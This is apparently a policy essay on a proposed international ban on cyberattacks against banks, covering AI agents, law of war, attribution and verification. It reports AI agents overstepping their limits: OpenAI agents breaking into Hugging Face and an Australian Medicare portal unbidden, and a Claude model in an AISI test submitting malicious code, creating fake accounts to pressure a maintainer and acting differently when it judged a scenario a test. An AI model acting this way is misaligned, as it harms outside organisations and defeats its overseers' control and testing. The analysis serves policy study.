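Banks are also giving their own AI agents access to internal systems. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator (DFSA), points out that the effects of such agents depend on their access, the controls around them and their skill. An intruder who takes over a bank's agent gets whatever access the bank gave it. The thieves who robbed Binance had hijacked one of the exchange's AI tools.

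### Attackers need hours, but banks need days

In July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned that attackers would have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term. Its note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), cited rapid progress on a test called The Last Ones. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 percent of the test on average, and a few months later the best models could finish it.

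The ESRB was most worried about patches, the updates that fix flaws in software. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. An agent can compare the old code with the new and write an attack on computers that still run the old version. According to the ESRB, this now takes hours instead of weeks.

If a supplier releases a patch for a bank's payment software on Monday morning, an agent might have a working attack by the evening. If the bank tests the patch until Thursday, it remains exposed for almost three days. But installing the patch untested could disrupt a system that moves billions. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

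The ESRB bases this argument on how banks work and gives no figures on how quickly they install patches. Banks that rely on old software or small suppliers are presumably slowest. The chair of the Financial Stability Board also expects trouble if banks can't adapt their procedures for testing changes and recovering from failures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

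The same models can help banks. A defender can search its own code for flaws before anyone attacks, and it has records of its systems that outsiders lack. Once everyone has patched a flaw, no attacker can use it. Advantages like these could let defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, which the ESRB expects in the long run. But defenders first need access to the models. Anthropic and OpenAI initially limited their strongest cyber models to selected organisations so that these could fix flaws early. By July, according to the ESRB, Anthropic had withdrawn its latest models from European institutions, citing American export controls.

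British regulators have also become more worried. In October the Financial Conduct Authority warned that firms' existing controls couldn't keep up (Hodge, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*, 2026). The next month it joined two other regulators in publishing non-binding recommended practices (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026). The Bank of England called cyber risk a more prominent threat to financial stability in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It will include attacks that use advanced AI in its 2027 resilience test (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026).

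Supervisors have an incentive to emphasize risks, and many of their warnings draw on the same few models and tests. The warnings don't show that AI has already made successful attacks on banks more common. But the ESRB wrote its note five months before the Zero Energy results, so those results can't have led it to exaggerate.

### Speed, intensity and control

Whether cheaper attacks weaken restraint depends partly on what made earlier attacks unattractive. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, offered an explanation in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Hackers want to act quickly, do a lot of damage and keep control of the effects, but improving one of these usually makes another worse, because hackers work inside systems that other people designed and can lock them out of. It takes time to learn how such a system works, and a hacker who hurries is more likely to be caught or to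 break the wrong thing. Greater damage usually requires deeper access, which takes longer or brings more risk.

Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine show the trade-off. The hackers behind the 2015 blackout prepared for months and kept close control, but the effects lasted only hours. NotPetya was faster and did far more damage, but it also hit Russian companies. If most cyberattacks either have brief effects or hurt the attacker's own companies, governments lose little by promising not to attack banks.

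AI agents mean that a government gives up more by keeping that promise, because they reduce the skilled labour needed for fast, damaging attacks. In the 2025 campaign, an operator who spent five minutes reviewing a two-hour job could in principle have supervised about 24 such jobs at once. A government could prepare attacks on many banks at the same time without needing a large team of experts for each.

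Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, could let more governments and gangs do this. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had roughly the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap held, a model with the skills of GPT-6 Astra would be free to download in the first half of 2027. But AISI cautions that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the sudden improvement that began with Mythos Preview.

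An agent can choose its targets more carefully than a worm can, because it can read the files on a computer and work out who owns it. A government could tell an agent to spare every bank outside the target country, and the agent would be able to obey, though it might not.

But the government would be relying on many agents to obey. If each stays within its instructions 99 times out of 100 and a government runs 200 of them, the chance that at least one violates them is about 87 percent. This assumes the agents make mistakes independently, which copies of one model may not do. They could all behave well for months and then all misread the same situation.

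AI makes attacks cheaper, but unreliable agents would still leave a cautious government afraid of causing damage abroad, the same fear that protected Iraq's banks in 2003. A government that cares less about such damage has little new reason to hold back. More obedient agents would cause fewer accidents, but they would also make a deliberate attack more tempting to the cautious government.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

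Agents have already broken into outside organisations without being told to. In the largest known case, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. In June 2026 another OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident completely unacceptable.

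In July, AISI caused an incident of its own during a routine cyber test with the safeguards off and the internet connected. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran the project. AISI described this as sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and said that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the situation, the model attacked just as often when told that the target was real and unrelated to the test. Yet when asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. An instruction not to attack banks might therefore fail even with a model that can explain why attacking them would be harmful.

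None of these targets was a bank, but the AISI incident resembles the way a state might use agents. Staff had given a capable model a hacking task, removed its safeguards and let it choose its own route. An intelligence agency might do the same to find out whether a foreign bank is moving money for an arms dealer. Reading the bank's records would break none of the proposed norms. But if the agent has to restart a database to reach them, and the restart stops the bank's payments for a day, the agency will have disrupted foreign infrastructure without deciding to. The victim would see only the outage, and if it had to wait three months for an explanation, as Australia did, it would probably blame a rival long before then.

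A government can reduce this risk by giving its agents narrower tasks and less access, or by keeping them out of foreign payment systems. It can't yet count on newer models to solve the problem. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed its July incident, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test, so they may behave worse when the target appears real.

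## Can the ban be written so that a breach is recognisable?

States could write a ban that makes falsifying a bank's ledger a clear breach, as long as the ban defines a breach by what happened to the bank and not by how the attacker's software worked. It is harder to write wording that covers hidden access that has done no damage yet, or thefts by gangs that a government tolerates. Wartime attacks are also hard to cover, because governments disagree about whether the law protects a bank's data at all.

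### Banning the damage or banning the machine

A target-based rule bans damage to financial systems by any means. A means-based rule bans only autonomous attacks, or allows any attack that a person has authorised. Suppose a foreign military wipes a clearing bank's records. The bank's engineers can soon tell that someone has broken a target-based rule, even if they don't know who. To recognise a breach of a means-based rule, they would also need to know how the attackers divided the work between people and software, which only the attackers know.

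Even the attackers may have no record of how much a person decided before launching the agent. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, grade operations by this on a five-level scale. At Level 1 the person specifies everything, such as a certain command to be run on a certain server at 2 a.m. At Level 3 the person names the server and the agent chooses the method. At Level 5 the person sets only a goal, such as disrupting an enemy's payments, and the agent also picks the banks. They found that existing tools for governing AI don't record this level. Cloud platforms could log it, but an operator could avoid the log by running the agent on private hardware, or make the log misleading by splitting a broad goal into narrow-looking instructions. Saito and her co-authors had civilian hackers in mind, and a military with its own data centres could do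 both more easily.

A means-based rule may also imply that human-run attacks are acceptable, a weakness it would share with the Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement.

The means-based rule deals directly with agents that stray from their instructions, and governments may be more willing to sign it because they wouldn't have to give up any targets. But they would have to give up some of the speed that makes agents useful. The United States seems reluctant to do that, since its cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both defence and disruption, as Just Security reports. China would probably be just as reluctant, judging by the campaign that Anthropic disclosed.

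A rule requiring human approval makes more sense inside each government, whose own inspectors can read the logs. Just Security recommends that senior officials authorise high-risk operations by the most capable agents and that someone document the risks beforehand. An international ban could then focus on damage. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre supports this division. It finds that autonomous cyber tools raise much the same core legal issues as other cyber operations but are more likely to have unintended effects.

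### Which institutions would it protect?

Central banks and the systems that settle payments between banks are the easiest to include in the ban, because there are few of them and many countries would suffer if they failed. But a major power might not promise to spare a central bank that was financing an enemy's army.

Commercial banks are harder to cover because there are thousands, and a few have ties to armed groups. The United States would probably not agree to protect a bank run by an organisation it considers terrorist. It would also want to keep acting against cryptocurrency exchanges that launder money. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized the website and servers of Garantex, an exchange that Russian criminals used. The ban could exempt seizures under a published court order, but Russia would probably object that the exemption mostly helps Western governments.

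Cloud suppliers raise a different problem because one data centre may hold both a bank's ledger and an army's files. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), warns that companies serving armed forces risk having their infrastructure treated as a military target. It wants states to separate military from civilian services where they can. Until they do, major powers are unlikely to spare an enemy's military cloud just because banks also use it.

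The ban could protect a bank's records and payments wherever they run, without protecting everything else the supplier does. Maurer and colleagues took this approach to data in 2017, using the phrase "wherever they are stored". An attacker could then delete the army's files but would have to leave the bank's ledger working. The ban would still rule out some attacks, such as cutting the power to the whole building.

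### Which acts would it forbid?

| Act | Should the ban cover it? | What major powers would probably want to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Copying data | No | Ordinary espionage |
| Theft | Yes, when a state does it | Legal seizure of criminals' money |
| Outage | Yes, above a minimum length | The option of stopping an enemy's payments in war |
| Changing or deleting records | Yes | Little in peacetime, but attacks on banks that serve an enemy's army |
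| Pre-positioning | Only if the intruder leaves a tool ready to do damage | Hidden access, as a deterrent |

The major powers will sign the ban only if it excludes espionage. interface, a Berlin think tank, says that states grudgingly accept spying for national security, and that the experts behind the 2017 edition of the Tallinn Manual agreed that customary law doesn't prohibit espionage as such. Customary law is made up of rules that bind states because states follow them in the belief that they must.

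Careful spies also change data when they delete the log entries that would expose them. Read literally, the 2017 draft's ban on manipulating the integrity of a bank's data would make those deletions a breach. The ban should therefore cover the records that show who owns and owes what, but not the logs that show who used a computer.

The ban needs a minimum outage length, or a slow website would count as a breach. Under international standards, operators of major payment systems should plan to resume service within two hours of a disruption, so two hours is a reasonable threshold. A state could still stop payments for 90 minutes without breaching the ban, but any lower limit would include many ordinary accidents.

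Defensive software can stop payments too. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) point out that automated defences can affect other countries when they block or reroute traffic. If a bank's AI mistakes a foreign clearing bank for an intruder and cuts the connection, customers in both countries may go unpaid. The ban should let institutions disconnect their own systems so that it doesn't punish them for defending themselves.

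### "Autonomous" and "knowingly"

A target-based ban needs the word "autonomous" only to make clear that autonomy is no excuse. States would find it difficult to agree on a more precise definition. Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* describes the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires three senior officials to check a new system against seven criteria before formal development. The criteria are meant to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. The 2023 version of the directive also exempts cyber capabilities. The United States and China would probably both refuse a definition that required a person to approve every step.

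The 2017 draft includes the words "knowingly" and "intentionally", which give governments a way to evade the ban. A government could give an agent a broad goal, avoid asking what the agent did next, and then deny both knowledge and intention.

International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) suggests judging states by the effects of their operations and by what they could reasonably have foreseen. After this year's incidents at Hugging Face and Medicare, governments would find it hard to claim that a straying agent was unforeseeable. They would probably still resist the test, because showing that they had taken care might require them to describe a secret operation.

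### Does the law of war protect a ledger?

In war, an army may attack only military objectives. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that an object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Commanders must apply this test to each object separately, so they can't declare a country's whole financial sector a target. Civilian use doesn't automatically protect a bank, however.

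These rules cover attacks on objects, and governments disagree about whether data are an object. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, found only 11 states that had taken up the question. Seven said yes and two wanted further study. Israel and Denmark said no, because they take an object to be something people can see and touch. Costa Rica, by contrast, names bank data among the civilian records that armies must protect. Biggio and Kastelic cite no position on this point from the United States, China or Russia.

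States also disagree about what counts as an attack. Of 24 that mention the term in their published positions, six require something like physical damage, 12 also count at least some operations that only disable a system, and six haven't decided.

Biggio and Kastelic use a hypothetical wiper program to show how much depends on these answers. The program deletes data in two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records, without damaging any equipment. Under the narrow reading, this isn't an attack, so the commander doesn't have to weigh the lost civilian records against the military gain, though a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians still applies. Under the broad reading, the commander may target only the military data and must count any loss of civilian data as harm. A wiper that spread through both centres without distinction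 would then be illegal.

When two targets offer a similar advantage, the law requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians less. Under the broad reading, a commander who could either bomb a military data centre or delete its files might therefore have to delete the files.

The American "war-sustaining" doctrine complicates matters further. Under the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, an object can be a target if it helps to sustain the enemy's war effort, even without a direct link to combat. Neither Trump administration has changed the manual's definition of a military objective, according to *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran’s electrical grid* (2026). Most states reject the doctrine, since almost every business in a country at war pays taxes that help to fund its army. Casey Biggerstaff, an American military lawyer cited in Just Security's *Expert Q&A*,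 defends a narrower version. Under his version, an attacker must still show a causal link to enemy military action, and a contribution to the enemy's general funds isn't enough.

### The bank that pays an army

In October 2024 Israel bombed branches of Al-Qard Al-Hassan, a Lebanese lender with about 300,000 borrowers, and called the lender the banking arm of the armed group Hezbollah. Pihl (2025), a US Navy lawyer writing in a personal capacity, defends the strikes in *Financial Institutions as Military Targets*. He compares them with the American-led bombing of Islamic State's oil trucks, which halved the group's oil revenue. He argues that the branches held servers and cash that Hezbollah needed to buy missiles, and that customers' loss of future banking services is too indirect to count as civilian harm.

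Others dispute the facts, saying that the deposits belonged to ordinary people and companies, and that Hezbollah got its money from Iran and wealthy donors. Even if Pihl is right about the facts, his argument would let a commander ignore the loss of banking services, and so shut down a bank with millions of customers in order to hurt a few military ones.

A bank that processes soldiers' wages, as Bank Sepah does, is linked to the army more closely than a business that merely pays taxes, but less directly than a depot that fuels tanks. Its status as a target also depends on whether the attacker treats the whole bank or only part of it as the object. In Just Security's examples, if the army uses two of a fuel depot's ten storage tanks, only those two are targets, but under the majority view, an army that uses one corner of a warehouse makes the whole building a target.

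A ledger seems more like the fuel depot, because each account is a separate record and an attacker can alter one without touching the others. If so, an army allowed to delete its enemy's payroll account would still be barred from deleting every account at the bank. The attacker would find it harder to argue that it couldn't separate the payroll account from the rest if its agent could read them all.

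States don't have to settle this dispute before they sign a ban, because they can promise not to do something that the law allows. But they would have to decide whether the ban permits reprisals, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. The Q&A explains that reprisals must be a proportionate last resort, publicly announced and approved at a high level. The United States doesn't accept that customary law forbids them against civilian property. An exception for reprisals would let each side justify wiping banks' data by pointing to the other's last attack, so the ban would be clearer without that exception.

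### Hackers at home and agents on the loose

In law, "due diligence" is a state's duty to stop harm to other countries from its territory. France, Germany and Japan consider this duty binding in cyberspace, while Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada have described it as voluntary, according to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a guide from a NATO-accredited research centre. The guide assumes that the duty binds every state. The legal scholar Jack Kenny argues that it doesn't, because states at the UN agreed only on a voluntary norm and have done too little since to create a binding one.

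A ban could avoid this argument by spelling out the duty, as the 2017 draft did for states that receive a victim's request. States should already do more in wartime. The ICRC says they must take all appropriate measures to keep civilian hackers on their territory from breaking the law of war.

For a state's own agents, the best guide is the law on disobedient officials. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, give the example of a military officer who uses official equipment to disable a foreign power grid without permission. The state is responsible even though the officer exceeded orders, but it isn't responsible for an official who hacks purely for private gain. Two of the four lawyers who wrote the paper are Chinese and two work in Europe, so experts from both places can at least share this view.

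They warn that AI can obscure the human agency on which the law bases responsibility. But the rule that makes a government responsible for its officials' actions should extend to software, because otherwise the government could escape responsibility by replacing an official with an AI agent.

Making a government responsible doesn't stop the agent. Operators who want to stay hidden may avoid contacting an agent inside a foreign network, so they may learn late that it has strayed. They could give it an expiry date or a shutdown command, though a military would worry that the enemy might discover the command. Just Security called this summer's accidental break-ins "warning shots" and argued that the stakes would be much higher with a government's own agents, because their task is to hack real targets. The law of war already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit as that law requires.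 Using an agent that its operators couldn't keep out of civilian banks might break that rule, at least for states that treat the operation as an attack.

### A draft clause and five cases

The following clause is the author's own illustration, and no government has proposed it.

> 1. In peace and in war, no state will use a cyber operation to change, delete or lock the records of what a financial institution's customers own and owe, or to stop its payments for more than two hours.
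> 2. "Financial institution" means a central bank, a payment or settlement system, or a licensed bank or exchange, including any supplier's system that runs its records or payments.
> 3. Paragraph 1 applies whatever tool the state uses, and whether or not a person ordered the damage. It does not cover reading data or carrying out a published court order.
> 4. No state will leave software in such a system ready to cause this damage.
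> 5. A state that learns of such damage by its own agents, or from its territory, will act to stop it and inform the victim within 24 hours.

**Intelligence collection in a payment network.** A state's agent spends a month copying messages that show who is paying an arms dealer. The rule clearly allows this. If the agent accidentally stops payments for three hours, the state has clearly broken the rule, but to comply with paragraph 5 it would have to admit that it was spying. Most governments would probably stay silent and hope the bank blamed a technical fault.

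**Wiping a military-linked bank** is also a clear breach, even in wartime and even if the bank pays the enemy's soldiers. The clause applies regardless of the dispute over lawful targets, which makes the breach clear but is also why armed forces would probably reject the clause. An exception for military accounts would make the clause easier to sign but breaches harder to recognise, since outsiders couldn't easily check whose accounts the attacker had deleted. The clause also covers only cyber operations, so a state could comply with it and still fire a missile at the bank's data centre.

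**A criminal theft that the state tolerates** A gang steals $50 million from a foreign bank by changing balances. The gang's government hasn't broken paragraph 1, but it breaks paragraph 5 if it learns of the theft and does nothing. The breach is clear if the victim sends the government the addresses of the gang's servers and they are still running a week later. If the police open an investigation that never ends, it is unclear whether the government has broken the rule. Chatham House (2026) likewise sees important limits to how far international law can restrain or punish cyber proxies. If the thieves are officials, the verdict may depend on whether they stole for the state or for themselves, which a victim could rarely prove.

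An intelligence agency sends an AI agent into an arms dealer's company, which is a permitted target. The agent finds the company's banking password, gets into the bank and locks thousands of accounts. The agency's government has broken the rule, whatever the agent's instructions were. Under the 2017 wording, the government could have replied that it didn't intend to manipulate anything. If the government says that someone else had stolen or hijacked the agent, it is unclear whether it broke the rule. If the agent had escaped from a private company's test, the government would have to act only once it learned of the damage.

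**Dormant access.** A hidden program set to wipe the ledger on a signal is a breach, but a stolen password that nobody has used is not. An AI agent that sits in the network and only reads is much harder to judge, because it doesn't need to carry destructive code and could write a wiper in minutes if its operators told it to. Until then, it could look exactly like an agent used only for spying. *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026) warns that agents may soon lie dormant across critical sectors before deleting data on a mass scale.

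A stricter clause could forbid foreign agents from controlling any account that can change the ledger. The bank's engineers could check for a breach themselves by looking at the hijacked account's permissions. But intruders often take over administrators' accounts just to move around a network, and those accounts can usually change almost anything. The clause would therefore outlaw much of the espionage that the major powers insist on keeping.

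## Could anyone tell who broke the rule, and whether a machine did it?

Investigators could probably establish that someone had attacked a bank, and within weeks or months they could often say who. It would be much harder to show that an AI agent had directed the attack, unless its developer came forward or the attackers left their files exposed. Evidence that a government ordered the attack usually comes from spying, so the country that holds it may not want to publish it, and the accused government can always call it a fabrication.

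### Four questions about one attack

The false balances at the clearing bank raise four separate questions, and the evidence that helps with one may be useless for another.

| Question | Most useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did an attack happen? | Forensic traces on the bank's computers, such as login records, changed files and leftover code | Software faults and dishonest staff can do the same damage, and intruders delete logs |
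| Who launched it? | Code and habits shared with earlier attacks, the servers used, and any money trail | Attackers copy each other's code and work through other countries' servers |
| Was an AI agent in charge? | Logs at the AI developer or cloud company, and the pattern of the commands | The attackers may run the model on their own machines |
| Did a state order it? | Intercepted messages, informants, contracts | Governments rarely show this evidence |

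Tampering is easier to detect in a ledger than in most systems, because other banks hold matching records that an intruder can't easily delete. But outsiders can confirm it only if the bank gives them access to its records. To identify the attacker, investigators compare the attack with earlier ones. According to Talos, the security research group of the American company Cisco, they look at the attackers' methods, choice of victims and servers, the traces they leave and the malware itself. After a theft, investigators can also trace the money. The Atlantic Council cites blockchain tracing that links more than $2 billion of thefts in 2025 to North Korea. But someone who wipes a ledger has no stolen money to launder, so the only payments to trace may be for servers and the use of an AI model.

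A recent American case shows how hard the fourth question is. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that a contractor group built the platforms while working for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The alleged targets included the Federal Reserve, according to The News International's *China hits back at US ‘state-sponsored’ cyberattack allegations* (2026). Even if all of this is right, knowing the company's clients doesn't establish who ordered a particular break-in, because a contractor may hack first and look for a buyer later.

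### How Russia framed North Korea

On 9 February 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* reported that the attack knocked out the Games' website and that many visitors couldn't print their tickets, which left seats empty.

Some clues pointed to North Korea. Talos found that the malware looked for a file with almost the same name as one the thieves had used at Bangladesh's central bank. It also erased large files in the same unusual way as a North Korean program, by overwriting only the first 4,096 bytes. Other clues pointed to China. The company Intezer found that 18.5 percent of the code matched a tool used by one Chinese group, and that a function for making encryption keys had previously appeared only in the software of another.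 The malware also spread through networks much as NotPetya had, which suggested Russia. Talos concluded that nobody could identify the attacker from the software alone.

The most convincing clue linking Olympic Destroyer to North Korea was forged. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden block, called a Rich header, that lists the tools used to build a program. Olympic Destroyer's header was identical to one in a North Korean program, but analysts at the Russian company Kaspersky found that it didn't match the rest of the malware, as the company's research blog, Securelist, explains. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a toolkit from the 1990s. The malware referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that toolkit came out, and it contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Somebody had copied the header from the North Korean program.

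The analysts then found another copy of the malware, which the attackers had apparently built less than two hours after they hit hotels near the Games. This copy had its true header, probably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it. They had also protected part of their operation with the password "123", while the North Koreans always used passwords of more than 30 characters, according to Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018).

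Kaspersky's evidence weakened the case against North Korea but did not identify Russia. By then, anonymous American officials had told *The Washington Post* that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses. SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) reported their claim on 25 February, about two weeks before Kaspersky published its findings. The officials presumably relied on secret intelligence. A government without such sources would have had only contradictory clues for most of that month, and it would have far less time in a banking crisis.

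The forgers also had help from published research. Recorded Future, a security company, recounts that researchers at BAE Systems had linked the Bangladesh malware to North Korea partly through its wiping function. Once the researchers had published the details, anyone could imitate that function. Publishing evidence about one attack can therefore help a later attacker blame someone else.

### What governments know and what they publish

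The United States formally accused Russia of the Olympic attack two years and eight months later, in a 2020 indictment that also covered the attacks on Ukraine's grid. Two of the six accused officers had developed parts of Olympic Destroyer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*. The department thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter for their help, so some of the evidence probably came from company records. Britain blamed the GRU with "high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*. That phrase describes how sure its analysts were, not a standard of legal proof. Russia is very unlikely to hand over the officers, so the case may never go to trial.

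Talos warned that the organisations with the best evidence, such as intercepted messages or reports from informants, may be the least willing to share it. If Washington published an intercepted call in which a Chinese officer ordered an attack on a bank, it would convince many governments, but the officer would also learn that the phone was tapped and could stop using it.

China rejected the American accusations of August 2026 within a day. Its foreign ministry said they lacked factual evidence, according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). The ministry then accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into China's National Time Service Center to prepare for large-scale sabotage. The centre keeps the country's official time, which banks and many other services depend on. China's Ministry of State Security first made this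 accusation in October 2025 and said it had solid evidence, according to Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026). The foreign ministry complains that Washington has never responded.

China's national computer emergency team published a technical report linking one of the tools to DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking framework that leaked online in 2017. The accusation may well be true, since a time service is an obvious target for an intelligence agency. But anyone could have copied from DanderSpritz after the leak, so the evidence is weak in the same way as the clues that pointed to North Korea in 2018. American officials also regularly ask the public to trust their secret sources, so they have little standing to object when China does the same.

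The newest American accusation is even harder to check. On 4 December *The New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to break into systems at the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. Beijing routinely denies such allegations, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that the anonymous officials behind the story were "quite confident" of the Chinese link to one of the break-ins. Faisal's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (2026) reports that a Chinese engineer released Artex this summer as a free tool for testing one's own defences. Anyone can download it, so its use alone doesn't identify the user.

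### Records that only the developer has

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can keep users' instructions along with the model's replies, account details and payment records. From these logs, it could learn what attackers asked for and how much they left to the agent, which is almost impossible to learn from the victim's side. Anthropic used what it could see of the 2025 spying campaign to estimate the agents' share of the work, and it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence, as Csernatoni and Pawlak note. But it published little technical evidence that outsiders could use to check these claims.

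The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much identifying an attacker can depend on the AI's developer. OpenAI's agents got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but said it didn't know which model the agent used or who was responsible. OpenAI held the best records, but it didn't notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, about six days after the break-in. It connected the activity to the break-in the next day and went public on 21 July.

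The two companies' first accounts also differed on how the agents got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to be sceptical of OpenAI's version until others corroborated it, partly because a story about a dangerously capable model also advertises the model. A developer may have stronger reasons to give a misleading account if the attacker is its own government.

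An attacker who downloads an open-weight model leaves no such logs with the model's developer. In early July 2026, up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwanese government systems. They broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Lee. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reported that the Israeli company Dream learned the details from an archive of nearly 1,400 files it found online. Even with those files, Dream couldn't tell which model had run the attack.

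Dream didn't name a group either. TechRadar reports that the archive contained notes in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. That fits the suspicion that the hackers were Chinese, but an agent can write in any language its operator chooses. Lee adds that Chinese developers don't report criminal misuse of their models. They would have little to report anyway if a model ran on someone else's computers.

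A state with its own model and data centre would hold all the logs itself. If it rented chips instead, the cloud company might have billing and traffic records, though probably not the agent's instructions.

Even complete logs may not convince a rival. In September the head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure, though he didn't allege that anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). If someone did use one against a Chinese bank, an American company would hold the best evidence, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it. Washington would face the same problem with logs from a Chinese developer.

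### Can a victim recognise an agent?

Hugging Face recognised the agent without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes software that seemed to be built for security research and took thousands of actions across many short-lived computing environments. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. A bank would be wise to have such a model ready before an attack.

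OpenAI's admission confirmed that Hugging Face was right. But one correct judgement is little evidence of how often the same method would mistake a fast script for an agent, or an agent for a person. Even a good test could mislead. Suppose a test recognises 90 percent of agent-run break-ins and wrongly flags 5 percent of all others. Out of 1,000 break-ins, 50 of them by agents, it would flag 45 correctly and about 48 wrongly, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

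Even a victim that knew who was responsible and that an AI agent carried out the attack wouldn't know whether the agent had exceeded its instructions. An agent ordered to wipe a ledger leaves the same traces in the bank's systems as one that was only supposed to read the ledger but wiped it anyway. The two cases differ in the agent's instructions, which the operator holds.

### When the attackers have no habits

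Investigators have long relied on attackers' habits, such as the passwords they choose and the hours they work, to identify them. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that AI agents undermine this kind of attribution. An agent can write new code for every target and work through the night. If ten groups use the same model, their code may look alike, and its style would be better evidence of which model wrote it than of which group used it.

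Agents could also make better forgeries. The GRU's hackers failed partly because their fake header didn't match the program underneath. An agent could check for such contradictions before every attack, and could choose a password as long as the North Koreans' own. Csernatoni and Pawlak also mention unintended false signals. A model that has learned from published malware might reproduce a known group's code because that code works.

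Some evidence doesn't depend on code, though. Attackers still need servers, and an intercepted order is just as useful to investigators when the hacker is a machine. Agents also leave more evidence, because they take thousands of actions and their operators can be careless. The hackers in Taiwan, for example, left their archive online, presumably by mistake.

AI will probably weaken attribution by private companies and small states, which rely on forensic clues, more than attribution by governments with large spy agencies. If so, more of the evidence will come from American and Chinese intelligence, and other countries will be less able to check it.

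### Why inspectors can't count cyber weapons

Missile treaties can work partly because missiles are large, expensive and hard to hide. Under New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until February 2026, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without making it less usable.

A hacking tool fits on a memory stick, and a state that deletes one copy in front of an inspector may have kept another. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, note that software agents can copy themselves and strike without the fuel, munitions and maintenance that physical weapons need. Satellites can see those supplies, so inspectors have much less to look for when they monitor a cyber unit.

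Showing a cyber weapon to inspectors can also make it useless. If the tool relies on an unknown flaw in banking software, an inspector who studied it could have the flaw fixed within days. A state would therefore refuse to show its best tools even if it never meant to use them against a bank. And finding a tool proves little, because banks hire security firms to break into their networks with similar software, and Artex began as a defensive tool.

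### What checks on AI chips would miss

Since inspectors can't count the tools, some researchers would check the computers that run AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways for states to do this:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that compare a data centre's power use with its declared work
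- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

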